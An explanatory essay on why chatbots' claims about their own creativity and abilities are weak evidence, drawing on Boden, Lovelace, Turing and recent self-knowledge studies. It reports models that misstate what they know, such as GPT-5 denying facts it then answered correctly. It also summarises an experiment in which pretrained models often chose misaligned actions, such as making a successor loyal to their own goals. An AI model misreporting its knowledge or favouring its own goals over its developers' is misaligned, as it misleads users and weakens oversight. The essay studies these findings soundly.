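# Whether AI systems' statements about their own abilities and creativity can be trusted

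## What a chatbot claims when it says it cannot innovate

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask a chatbot whether it understands what it writes, can do a certain job, or can have a new idea. Its answers are self-reports, meaning statements a model makes about itself. Many self-reports concern capability, which is what a model can do under stated conditions (a given prompt, given tools, a given number of attempts), whether or not it does so by default. A self-report may understate or overstate a capability, and finding out which requires measuring the capability in some other way.

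Chatbots often say something like "I only recombine patterns from my training data; I cannot truly innovate". Maciej posted one such conversation with ChatGPT on OpenAI's community forum, under the title *Chat GPT admits that his conversations are based on statistical adding*. He gave ChatGPT conclusions to confirm instead of asking open questions. The conclusions were that it did not understand language, that it pretended to be human, and finally that it could not come up with anything new to humanity. ChatGPT replied to the last one that it could suggest novel combinations of information but lacked "true creativity", that models of its kind could not produce groundbreaking concepts on their own, and that "the true generation of new ideas remains a uniquely human capability".

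The title of Maciej's post presented ChatGPT's answer as an admission. Another forum member objected that nobody should rely on what ChatGPT writes about itself. When Maciej asked what was wrong with the answer, the reply was that it could all be correct but asking was still pointless. This objection has merit. A person's admission is useful evidence because they normally know the facts and have some motive to hide them. Neither condition obviously holds for ChatGPT, so its answer might be true and still be poor evidence.

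### How a language model produces the answer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, describe the model as a probability distribution over such sequences, which factorises into one prediction per token:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

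A chatbot generates everything it writes, including what it writes about itself, using the probability of each next token given all the tokens before it.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text, including much of the web, and adjust its parameters (billions of numbers) so that it assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next. That text includes a lot of human writing about what computers can and cannot do, much of it older than the model. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant. They have the model write answers, score them, often with the help of human raters, and adjust the parameters again to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training also shapes how the assistant talks about itself.

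Each time a user sends a message, the model receives it as part of one long text that also includes the conversation so far. This text usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider that the user does not see. When Maciej asked about novelty, the text already included two replies in which ChatGPT described itself as an analyser of patterns with no understanding or intentions, so a third similar reply was likely.

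The program then samples the next token. Suppose the reply so far reads "I do not possess true". The model might give "creativity" a probability of 0.5, "understanding" 0.3 and "emotions" 0.1, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (these numbers are invented). The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Providers can exclude unlikely tokens, or sharpen or flatten the distribution, but some randomness usually remains, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try.

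This procedure does not require the model to attempt something innovative and check the result, so the model can produce a fluent, confident statement about its ability without having tested it. The statement may still be true. The same procedure gives the correct boiling point of water because the training text contains good evidence about water. The text contains much less evidence about the abilities of a model that did not exist when most of it was written. A model's internal state may still carry usable information about the model itself, and researchers have run introspection experiments to test this. A model's claim that it can innovate comes from the same procedure and deserves the same caution.

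It is also unclear whether the "I" in "I cannot" refers to the model alone or to a larger system that uses it. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that people use "large language model" loosely for whole applications built around one. In an agent, for example, a program runs the model in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and code, the program runs the code and adds the result to the text, and the model continues until it writes a final answer. A model that fails at a problem in a single reply may solve it in such a loop.

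### Three claims in one sentence

"I only recombine patterns from my training data; I cannot truly innovate" combines three claims that need different evidence. The results claim is that the model produces nothing both new and valuable. The process claim is that it works only by recombining what it took in during training. The nature claim is that it has no intention or experience, so nothing it makes can be real innovation. ChatGPT made all three claims to Maciej, saying that it produces no groundbreaking concepts, uses nothing beyond its training data, and has no personal motivations.

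Testers can settle only the results claim by examining outputs. Eunice Yiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried a test of this kind in 2023. The Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* reports that Yiu concluded AI "is not an innovator". The team gave text descriptions of everyday objects to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. One task was to draw a circle without a compass, choosing between a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. On problems like this, children picked the effective tool 85% of the time and adults 95%, while the models ranged from 8% to 75%.

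This is the right kind of evidence, but the conclusion goes well beyond it. The gap between the worst model and the best was far wider than the gap between the best model and the children, so the results don't support a general claim about "AI". The scores are also from 2023 models. And picking a teapot from a list of three is quite different from what most people mean by innovation.

A good score would not have refuted the process claim. In MIT Technology Review's *AI just beat a human test for creativity* (2023), Ryan Burnell of the Alan Turing Institute discusses chatbots that did well on the Alternate Uses Task, in which people list unusual uses for a common object. He points out that the training data might have contained that test, in which case the score measures the model's past knowledge. To find out, researchers would need to search the training data or trace the computation inside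 the model. They would also need to define "recombining", since every English sentence recombines known words. The process claim has content only if it specifies the pieces and the permitted ways of joining them.

Some people infer what a model can produce from how it works. A University of South Australia (2025) release presents a study in which Professor Cropley calculates the creativity of language models from their internal mechanics. He says that a skilled writer or artist can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that an LLM "never will." This is a claim about output, so a single original and effective output would refute it, however the model works. Such reasoning can suggest where a model will have trouble, but finding out whether it does requires examining what it produces. The chatbot makes the same inference when it says it cannot innovate because it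 recombines existing material.

Another reason output tests cannot settle the nature claim is that many people who hold it would not give it up whatever a computer produced. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who wrote on computers and creativity for decades, notes in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that many people would refuse to call a computer creative even if it produced theories as ground-breaking as Einstein's. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she therefore separates the philosophical claim that a computer could never "really" be creative from the factual claim that it could never produce work that appears creative. She thought the first had no clear answer and the second was already mistaken.

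### What counts as creative

The results claim still needs a definition of creativity. Most psychologists use the standard definition, on which a creative product is both new and valuable (or "effective", or "appropriate"). Novelty alone is not enough, since a random string of letters may be new but worthless. Kant made a similar point when he remarked that there can be original nonsense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) records some dissent over value. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, for instance, hold that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it kills its victims too soon to work as a torture device. Boden adds a third condition, that the product be surprising.

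Boden's terms for two senses of "new" are still in use. An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to whoever has it, and H-creative (historically creative) if nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's image is not H-creative, because Shakespeare used it first, but it would be odd to deny her credit for it. It is P-creative because she did not copy it. A teacher can find out with fair confidence whether a child has read *Macbeth*, but a user without access to a language model's training data cannot find out whether a given idea was in it. H-creativity is easier to check in this respect, because anyone can search the published record, though the search may miss something.

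Maciej's phrase "new to humanity" describes H-creativity, a standard most people do not meet on most days. Boden repeats the AI pioneer Seymour Papert's warning against "the superhuman human fallacy", the habit of declaring AI a failure because it does not match the greatest human achievements. A chatbot that disclaims "groundbreaking" ideas and calls new ideas "uniquely human" is comparing its ordinary performance with humanity's best.

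Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea:

- **Combinational** creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system.
- **Exploratory** creativity finds something new inside an existing style of thought, which she calls a conceptual space. When Dickens described Scrooge as "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", he was using a freedom that English grammar had always allowed, namely to pile up adjectives before a noun.
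- **Transformational** creativity changes the rules of the space. Chemists had taken organic molecules to be open strings of carbon atoms; Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that constraint and proposed that benzene is a ring, an idea the old rules excluded.

In this scheme, a chatbot that says "I only recombine" is still describing a recognised form of creativity, and the one Boden considered in 2009 to be the hardest of the three for a computer. She wrote that a program could easily produce new combinations "until kingdom come". Producing mostly interesting ones was difficult because it takes the sort of broad knowledge of the world and of culture that an adult builds up over a lifetime, which no AI system then had. Pretraining on much of the web has since supplied a large part of that knowledge.

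If "truly innovate" means transformation, the denial applies to most human work as well. Boden says that even historically creative artists and scientists mostly do exploration, and that Mozart, or Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring spaces that rarer transformations had opened. She also concedes that the boundary between exploration and transformation is not sharp. Any change of rule, however small, makes something new possible, so somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental.

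### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The claim that a computer cannot innovate is much older than chatbots. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and could follow an analysis but not anticipate new truths. She was trying to prevent exaggerated ideas of the machine, but she also warned that people tend to overrate a new thing at first and then undervalue it when they discover their mistake.

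Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's remark as one of several objections to the idea that machines might think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to believe the engine could originate anything, but added that this did not prove that it couldn't. Because the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, it could in principle have imitated any digital machine that could originate something, given enough storage and speed.

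Turing then considered two variants of the objection. The first is that a machine can "never do anything really new". He replied by asking who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or result from following well-known general principles. This is a fair reply to the process claim, since Turing is asking the objector to name a process that humans have and machines lack. The second variant is that a machine can never "take us by surprise". Turing reported that machines surprised him very often, because he did not work out in advance everything that followed from what he had told them. Anyone who thinks machines cannot surprise us is assuming that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it grasps the fact.

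Turing's reply that machines surprise him is weaker than its fame suggests. Surprise shows that a person failed to foresee an output, not that the output was good. A faulty voltmeter can surprise its owner, and Turing attributed some of his surprises to his own slipshod calculations. He also expected his critic to answer that the surprise came from a creative act in Turing's own mind and was no credit to the machine. He observed that this answer returns the argument to consciousness. In the terms used above, the critic has switched from the results claim to the nature claim.

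Turing's better reply to Lovelace comes later in the paper, where he discusses machines that learn. He predicted that their teachers would often be very largely ignorant of what goes on inside them, which makes it strange to say that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Language models fit this description closely. Their developers choose the data, the training procedure and the scoring, but no one writes the rules by which a model composes a paragraph. Lovelace's reasoning, that a person must know how to specify each operation, therefore doesn't apply to them. A given model might still be unable to innovate, but showing this would take fresh evidence, which a chatbot does not supply by repeating Lovelace's conclusion about itself.

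### Creative products and creative makers

Franceschelli and Musolesi offer a way of sorting such disputes. From a functionalist perspective, creativity is a matter of the observable properties of a product: whether it is new, valuable and surprising. From an ontological perspective it also depends on the process behind the product, on the maker, and on the maker's relation to a surrounding culture. The results claim belongs to the functionalist perspective, and the process and nature claims mostly to the ontological one. (It helps to keep those two apart all the same, since researchers can investigate a mechanism even where they have no agreed test for experience.)

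Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that agents built on language models already produce things that are valuable, new and surprising, and so have functionalist creativity of the combinational and exploratory kinds, but not the transformational kind. They cite GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, which found a pattern in a series of expressions in theoretical physics and arrived at a new general formula. They class this as extrapolation, a step beyond the known examples along dimensions they already have. They argue that transformation requires "hyperpolation", a step into a dimension the examples lack. A model that samples from a learned distribution of human language stays inside the space defined by that language, and so do the tools it writes for itself.

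That last step again infers what a system can produce from how it works. The paper itself says the inference holds unless fine-tuning (further training after pretraining) has pushed the model away from the human text it learned from. Reinforcement learning against a measure of correctness may do that. The paper also grants that testing for transformational creativity is an open problem, and perhaps an unsolvable one. It dates from April 2026, and AI systems have continued to produce new results in mathematics since then. Its finding that agents do have the other two kinds of creativity is better supported, because it rests on things the agents have made.

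On the ontological side, Franceschelli and Musolesi find that agents have moved closer to being creative. An agent can produce a draft, evaluate it and try again, which resembles the creative process as psychologists describe it. It can also respond to an environment and to other agents. In their view, three gaps remain. Agents have no intrinsic motivation and work only on what they are given, they do not learn continually because an episode does not change the model's parameters, and they are not intentional agents. Franceschelli and Musolesi write that intelligence may be enough to *do* something creative, but that *being* creative, on the stricter philosophical definitions, also requires sentience.

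Whether creativity requires intention is disputed. The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone knocking over paints in a studio, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original picture. Because the person was merely lucky, Gaut concludes that creativity requires an agent who means to do something. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, applies a similar condition to AI. She grants that current models may have a claim to novelty and value, but argues that they are not creative because they lack agency and curiosity.

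Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, want to drop the condition that creativity requires intention. Its defenders appeal to how people ordinarily use the word "creative", but they argue that this usage has changed, since the phrase "creative AI" has risen steeply in published books since about 2017. They concede that some of those books may be denying that AI is creative, so the count is weak support. Their stronger argument explains the spilled paint differently. They say that calling someone creative credits them with an ability, an internal organisation that could also produce new, valuable and surprising things in other circumstances. The person who stumbled in the studio has shown no such ability. Intentions are good evidence of the ability in humans, but other evidence can be enough. If they are right, a long and varied record of good outputs counts towards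 calling a model creative, which makes the nature claim somewhat easier to test. If Gaut and Brainard are right, the claim remains as hard to test as before.

The chatbot's claim that it cannot innovate may therefore be true by Brainard's standard and false by the standard definition, even though its outputs are the same in both cases. Someone who quotes the claim to show that AI will not produce a new proof or a new drug is treating a defensible statement about the maker as a prediction about its products.

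### Four kinds of self-report

"I cannot innovate" is also only one kind of self-report. Models make at least three others, and each calls for its own check.

A model can forecast how it will do on a particular task before attempting it, for instance by putting its chance of solving a certain equation at 70%. A tester can check such forecasts by having the model try many times, or on many equations, and comparing the forecasts with the successes. A model can also state its confidence after answering, when it can draw on the working it has written out, and the tester can compare that confidence with whether the answer was right. Finally, a model can describe finished work, claiming for instance that it ran the tests and they passed, that it found a proof without looking anything up, or that an idea is original. To check these claims, the tester needs records, such as the log of what the program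 executed or the earlier literature.

General statements about ability are the hardest to check because they name no task, tools or number of attempts, and the meaning of their key words can shift during a conversation. Lyton's *ChatGPT Has Nothing To Say* describes a conversation in which ChatGPT first required creative work to be completely new and, moments later, treated creativity as a matter of degree. When asked where its own ideas fell on that scale, it placed them towards the derivative end. That rating cannot usefully be called right or wrong, because the scale had just changed. One counterexample would refute a flat denial such as the one Maciej received, but only if the parties had agreed beforehand on what "true creativity" meant, and a defender of the denial can always answer that the example was not *truly* new. A forecast about a named problem leaves much less room for that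 reply.

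## What models learn about AI from their training text

Pretraining supplies most of what a new model has learned about AI, and the pretraining text describes other, mostly weaker systems.

Developers stop adding to a model's training text at a date called the knowledge cutoff, then spend months training and testing the model before they release it. OpenAI gives September 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI built by combining many standard tests into one score, gives an idea of how much models can improve in that time. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024. By the next April, three stronger models had come out, the last of them o3 at 147, all after GPT-5's pretraining text ended. After the first reasoning models appeared (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer),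 the top score rose by about 14 points a year. If a model is released a year after its cutoff, the best models described in its training text therefore score roughly 14 points below the best models at its release.

The typical page about AI in a model's training text is older than the model's cutoff date suggests. People keep writing about a model for years, so when data collection stops, there is far more text about old models than about the newest ones. A model's knowledge may also end before its stated cutoff. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, on dated economic and financial facts. The model did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021.

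The training text also includes a long line of arguments, from Lovelace's notes onwards, that machines cannot create. The older arguments are not marked as being about different, weaker machines, so they can influence a new model's answer when a user asks whether it can have an original idea. Post-training can correct this by teaching the model a name and a description of itself, and a system prompt can add the model's version and the current date. Without such a correction, the model describes itself as the kind of AI described in its training text. *The Identity Crisis* (Liang, 2025) reports that GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3 at its launch.

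### Models know their family but not their version

Models' names are a good place to look for this effect because anyone can check them. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports tests of whether four reasoning models could identify themselves. None ever gave its exact name, but in 314 of 320 trials they gave the right family, such as Claude (Anthropic's models) or Gemini (Google's).

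Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, found the same pattern in the latest Claude and OpenAI models. Variengien asked each one which AI model it was, with no system prompt, and let it name several candidates with a probability for each. The models correctly identified their family, but not their tier (Anthropic sells Claude in several sizes, including the small Haiku and the large Opus) or their version, such as Opus 5 as against Opus 5.5. Variengien calls these "quick experimental results", dated 5 December 2026, and nobody has yet had time to repeat them, though the finding about names agrees with the earlier tests.

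The outdated-text explanation also predicts this. A family name has been in the training text for years, but a new version's name appears in almost none of it. Users rarely notice, because the system prompt in an ordinary chat window states which version the model is.

Variengien also had the models estimate their own ECI, and recent models underestimated theirs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave themselves about the same score, although Fable 5.2 is among the strongest public models and Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap tier. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5, set a record of 161 on the index in June 2026, ProPakistani reported. The two estimates alone would not help someone decide which model to give a hard problem to.

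To estimate its own ECI score, however, a model needs some knowledge of the scale as well as of its own ability. A model that has read only about scores from before its cutoff may pick a number near the top of those, which would be too low if newer models score higher. It could still have a fair idea of which problems it can solve. The low estimate would still come from old text, but the model would be misjudging the scale more than its own ability.

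Variengien's follow-up is harder to explain by old text alone. The models had free access to the web and could run code to test their own capabilities, yet they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model found its own knowledge cutoff and assumed that it must be a model released later. That inference is sensible, but any outsider who knew the cutoff could make it too. Old text accounts for a low starting estimate, but a model that could look up its competitors and attempt hard problems should have revised its estimate more. Models may have difficulty turning the results of a few improvised tests into an ECI score, or post-training may have made them less likely to rate themselves highly.

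Variengien guesses that outside evidence, such as the record of earlier models in the pretraining text, shapes a model's picture of itself more than its own behaviour does. Recent models have been through millions of practice episodes on very hard tasks, which a person would probably remember. But this kind of training adjusts the parameters to make successful steps more likely, and it need not leave any statement that the model succeeded. A model could therefore become much better at proofs without becoming any more likely to say that it is good at them.

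### Guessing by reputation

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested whether models could recognise their own writing. Ten models from eight developers each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all the texts. In one task, each model said whether it had written each text. Always answering no would have been right 90% of the time, but the models' average accuracy was 82% on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones. In the other task, the models picked each text's author from a list of the ten and were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

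The models guessed GPT and Claude models too often. Those models had written 40% of the texts but received 94% of the guesses on the shorter texts and 97.7% on the longer ones. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author, even though nine of the ten gave the right model family every time the researchers asked who they were. The researchers could read the reasoning of four models, which often ranked GPT, Claude and Gemini as top-tier and credited good writing to them. GPT-5 at one point dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up option, saying OpenAI had not released it yet.

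Failing such a test is weak evidence about self-assessment, since many people would struggle to pick out their own hundred-word explanation of a technical topic from ten competent ones. The bias towards famous names is more relevant here, because the models seem to have relied on reputations, which they know from text.

Reputation can raise a model's claims about itself as well as lower them. When asked who it was, GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, identified itself as Claude in half of the trials, and it claimed nearly half of all the texts as its own. Bai and colleagues suggest that it mistook itself for Claude and attributed good writing to Claude. They could not test whether training data caused the bias, and add that companies may have deliberately trained their models not to recognise themselves.

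### Earlier chatbots in later training data

GLM identified itself as Claude, which suggests that outdated self-descriptions can also come from text written by other chatbots. In Maciej's conversation, for example, ChatGPT denied that it could produce anything groundbreaking. That answer is now on a public forum, where developers can collect it as training text for a later model. People have posted many such answers since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A model trained on them learns a weaker model's disclaimer as the way an AI assistant answers questions about creativity. Users may then post the new model's disclaimer too, and the next model can learn from that.

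Developers sometimes also deliberately train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. A 2026 blog post, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, cites Anthropic's public accusation that three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Unless a developer filters them out, the other model's answers about itself end up in the training data along with its answers about subjects such as chemistry.

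Names again make this easier to trace. The same post describes a test of 102 models with no system prompt, in which 38 gave a different model's name as their own at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%, and reasoned in one answer that it should reply "As ChatGPT". Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came second at 39% and introduced itself as Claude.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek on another. Ordinary web text could account for that, so a wrong name doesn't by itself prove distillation. One reader of the post commented, without giving data, that models trained on text from before 2022 and then fine-tuned without a name will claim to be Siri or Alexa. If so, a model without a name of its own identifies itself as whichever assistant appears most in its training text. A model that has picked up Claude's name has plausibly picked up some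 of Claude's disclaimers too, but this is an inference, because the sweep checked only names.

### Facts that models deny knowing

Old text cannot fully explain why models understate their abilities. Qian and colleagues built their test from 2,226 dated facts about the United States between 1999 and 2026, covering economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. One prompt asked the model to choose the right value from a short list. Another listed each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. The researchers scored knowledge on only 1,340 of the facts, leaving out numerical ones that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would get about 27% of those 1,340 right.

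GPT-5 said it did not know 46% of the scored facts from before its knowledge cutoff, but it chose the right value for 75% of those. For facts from after the cutoff, it chose the right value 33% of the time. The gap between what it got right and what it claimed to know was widest for share prices, where it was right 59% of the time and claimed to know 5% of the prices. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "guessed" the correct $55.51.

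Some of this may depend on what counts as knowing. Recognising a price among four is easier than recalling it, and "I don't know, but my guess would be" can be an honest description of partial knowledge. Still, a 75% success rate is high for things a model says it does not know, and anyone who took the denials literally would badly underestimate the model.

GPT-5 was right about how far its training text reached, since its claims to know things stopped in the same quarter as its knowledge. Two small Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, claimed to know about 70% of the facts but got only 36% or 37% of the scored ones right. The weakest models claimed to know the most, whereas models repeating one common view of what an AI knows should have made such claims at similar rates. Differences in post-training might explain this pattern. For instance, developers may have trained the stronger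 models harder not to state doubtful figures with confidence, but Qian and colleagues did not test that.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li, 2026) is closer to the outdated-text account. Li measured which names models recognise, examined what they reported about their own knowledge, and concluded that introspection "reads a corpus prior, not its own knowledge". A corpus prior is an expectation formed from the training text as a whole. On this reading, a model asked whether it knows something answers based on how likely such a thing is to be known, rather than on what it has retained. That would fit GPT-5's denials about share prices, which few people know from memory.

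### Experiments that change the text

Models' answers about AI in general are also suspiciously similar. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models a survey question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing their training data, including published polls, and 18% of their explanations did refer to surveys, experts or forecasters. However, the models' estimates rose with their price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, which simple echoing does not obviously predict.

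Kauk suggests withholding the published estimates from training to see whether the model still gives the same answer. This is the right sort of test because it changes only the suspected cause, but it can require pretraining a model from scratch, which takes a lot of computing. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on models' behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*, using about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for each model.

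They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters each. The first read ordinary web text. For the second they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with fictional evil machines such as HAL 9000, which meant replacing 9.3% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth read the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (third model) or well (fourth). The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered the situations in some of the questions but not in others. The models chose the bad action at these rates, before any post-training:

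| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI therefore affects how it acts when it plays the part of an AI. The second column is a check that the models had not merely learned the answers to particular questions. Of the good and bad examples, only the good ones carried over to new situations.

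The effect weakened in post-training but did not disappear. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. So a model trained on more claims that AI cannot create may not make more such claims once it is a finished chatbot.

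Tice and colleagues measured which actions models chose, and pretraining text may affect models' statements about their abilities differently. To test the outdated-text explanation, researchers could pretrain matched models with and without text about what AI cannot do, ask each about its creativity before and after post-training, and measure what each can actually produce, in case the filtering changed that too. A first version would not need a full pretraining run, because Tice and colleagues got most of their improvement by adding documents only in the last tenth of pretraining. If a model that had read no such claims in pretraining began to disclaim creativity only after post-training, the cause would have to be the training that turned it into an assistant.

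## How assistant training and the wording of a question shape the answer

Post-training can lead a model to describe itself modestly even if nobody at the company decided that it should. It is enough that the people who score its answers slightly prefer modesty to confidence.

### From a slight preference to a fixed answer

In a common form of post-training, raters read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score, r. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is:

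P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two answers with equal scores split the raters evenly, and a larger gap means a more lopsided vote.

Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. With nothing but the score to guide it, a chatbot tends to drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty is a constant, β, times the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the answers the new model gives. (Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The best trade-off between reward and penalty is:

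new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty, so the reward can move the model further.

Suppose a user asks whether the model can have original ideas, and the model has only two possible answers, a modest "no" and a confident "yes". Raters prefer the modest answer 60 to 40. Those are odds of 1.5 to 1, so the gap in reward is ln 1.5 = 0.405. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the modest answer by exp(0.405 / 0.1), which is about 58. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the finished chatbot gives the modest one about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the confident one.

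The result also depends on where the model started, which is how pretraining comes in. A model that has read many claims that machines cannot create may begin with a high share of modest answers. This table gives the final share for the same invented raters:

| Modest answers before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

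The formula doesn't include the model's ability, so a weak model and a strong one that start with the same odds and face the same raters will end up describing themselves in the same way. Ability would matter if raters preferred the true answer, but they can't quickly check which of two sentences about originality is true, whereas they could check a claim about the boiling point of water. The formula applies equally to confident answers. If raters had preferred the confident answer 60 to 40, the chatbot would claim to be original 98% of the time.

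The example is heavily simplified. A real model can give countless answers that differ in length, politeness and detail as well as modesty, and a rater may pick the modest one because it is better written. The reward model only estimates what raters like, and training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. The formula also gives the same result whether every rater leans slightly towards modesty or 60% always choose the modest answer and 40% never do. Developers also use other methods, such as having a model grade answers against written principles or rewarding answers that a program can check. The 98% illustrates how much training can amplify a small preference and is not an estimate for any real chatbot.

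The formula also handles each question separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 document on how the company wants its Claude models to behave, reports that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up, even when this does not serve the person, might come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the user's needs. By the same reasoning, rewarding disclaimers in medical answers could make a model more modest about its mathematical ability. This is an extrapolation from Anthropic's example, but researchers could test it by training a model on medical disclaimers alone and then asking it about its mathematical ability.

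Companies adjust how readily a model adds caveats. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback about tone and flow. In January, OpenAI had changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make its default personality more conversational. Neither note mentions creativity, but a user who compared a model's self-descriptions before and after such an update could easily mistake a change in style for a change in ability.

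### What the companies ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models towards published descriptions of good behaviour, so anyone can check these for an instruction to deny creativity. Their rules on honesty mostly weigh against such a denial.

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has", so understatement is a fault as well as overstatement. It also asks Claude never to create a false impression of itself, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. The statement "I only recombine patterns from my training data" could well create such an impression. It may be true in some sense, but many readers will take it to mean that the model can't produce anything new and valuable. In a list of safe behaviours, Anthropic adds that Claude should try to predict its own behaviour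 accurately when asked.

The constitution also describes Claude as distinct from all the earlier conceptions of AI in its training data, and says this data probably does not reflect the kind of entity each new model is. It adds that Claude and its successors might solve problems that have stumped humanity for generations. Training on that sentence could correct a model's habit, learned from older text, of understating its abilities, but it could just as easily lead the model to overstate them. Variengien found that recent Claude models still place themselves too low on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so if the passage has an effect, it has not been enough to remove the error.

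OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to be explicit when it cannot fulfil an instruction and then to attempt the rest of the request. This rule applies to particular tasks and does not support a general disclaimer. According to the release notes, in August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Going by that title, a model that described only its limits would be following half of the section. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI now asks models to be transparent about what they know and do not know.

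Rules about feelings and consciousness are separate from rules about abilities, though one reply often covers both subjects. OpenAI designed its version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 not to imply that it is conscious or has emotions, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT For Teens' With Stronger Safeguards* (2026). This is meant to keep teenagers from forming a relationship with a chatbot. Anthropic leaves the question more open for Claude. It says that it does not know whether Claude has experiences, that Claude may have limited ability to introspect on any emotions it has, and that Claude should not be paralysed by fear of over-claiming or under-claiming feelings.

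Neither approach implies anything about whether a model can find a proof. Yet ChatGPT told Maciej both that it had no personal motivations and that it could not produce groundbreaking concepts. Training a model to deny having feelings might also make it more likely to deny having ideas, since human writing about machines often says they have neither. This would be another case of narrow training having a broad effect, and it could happen without any company intending it.

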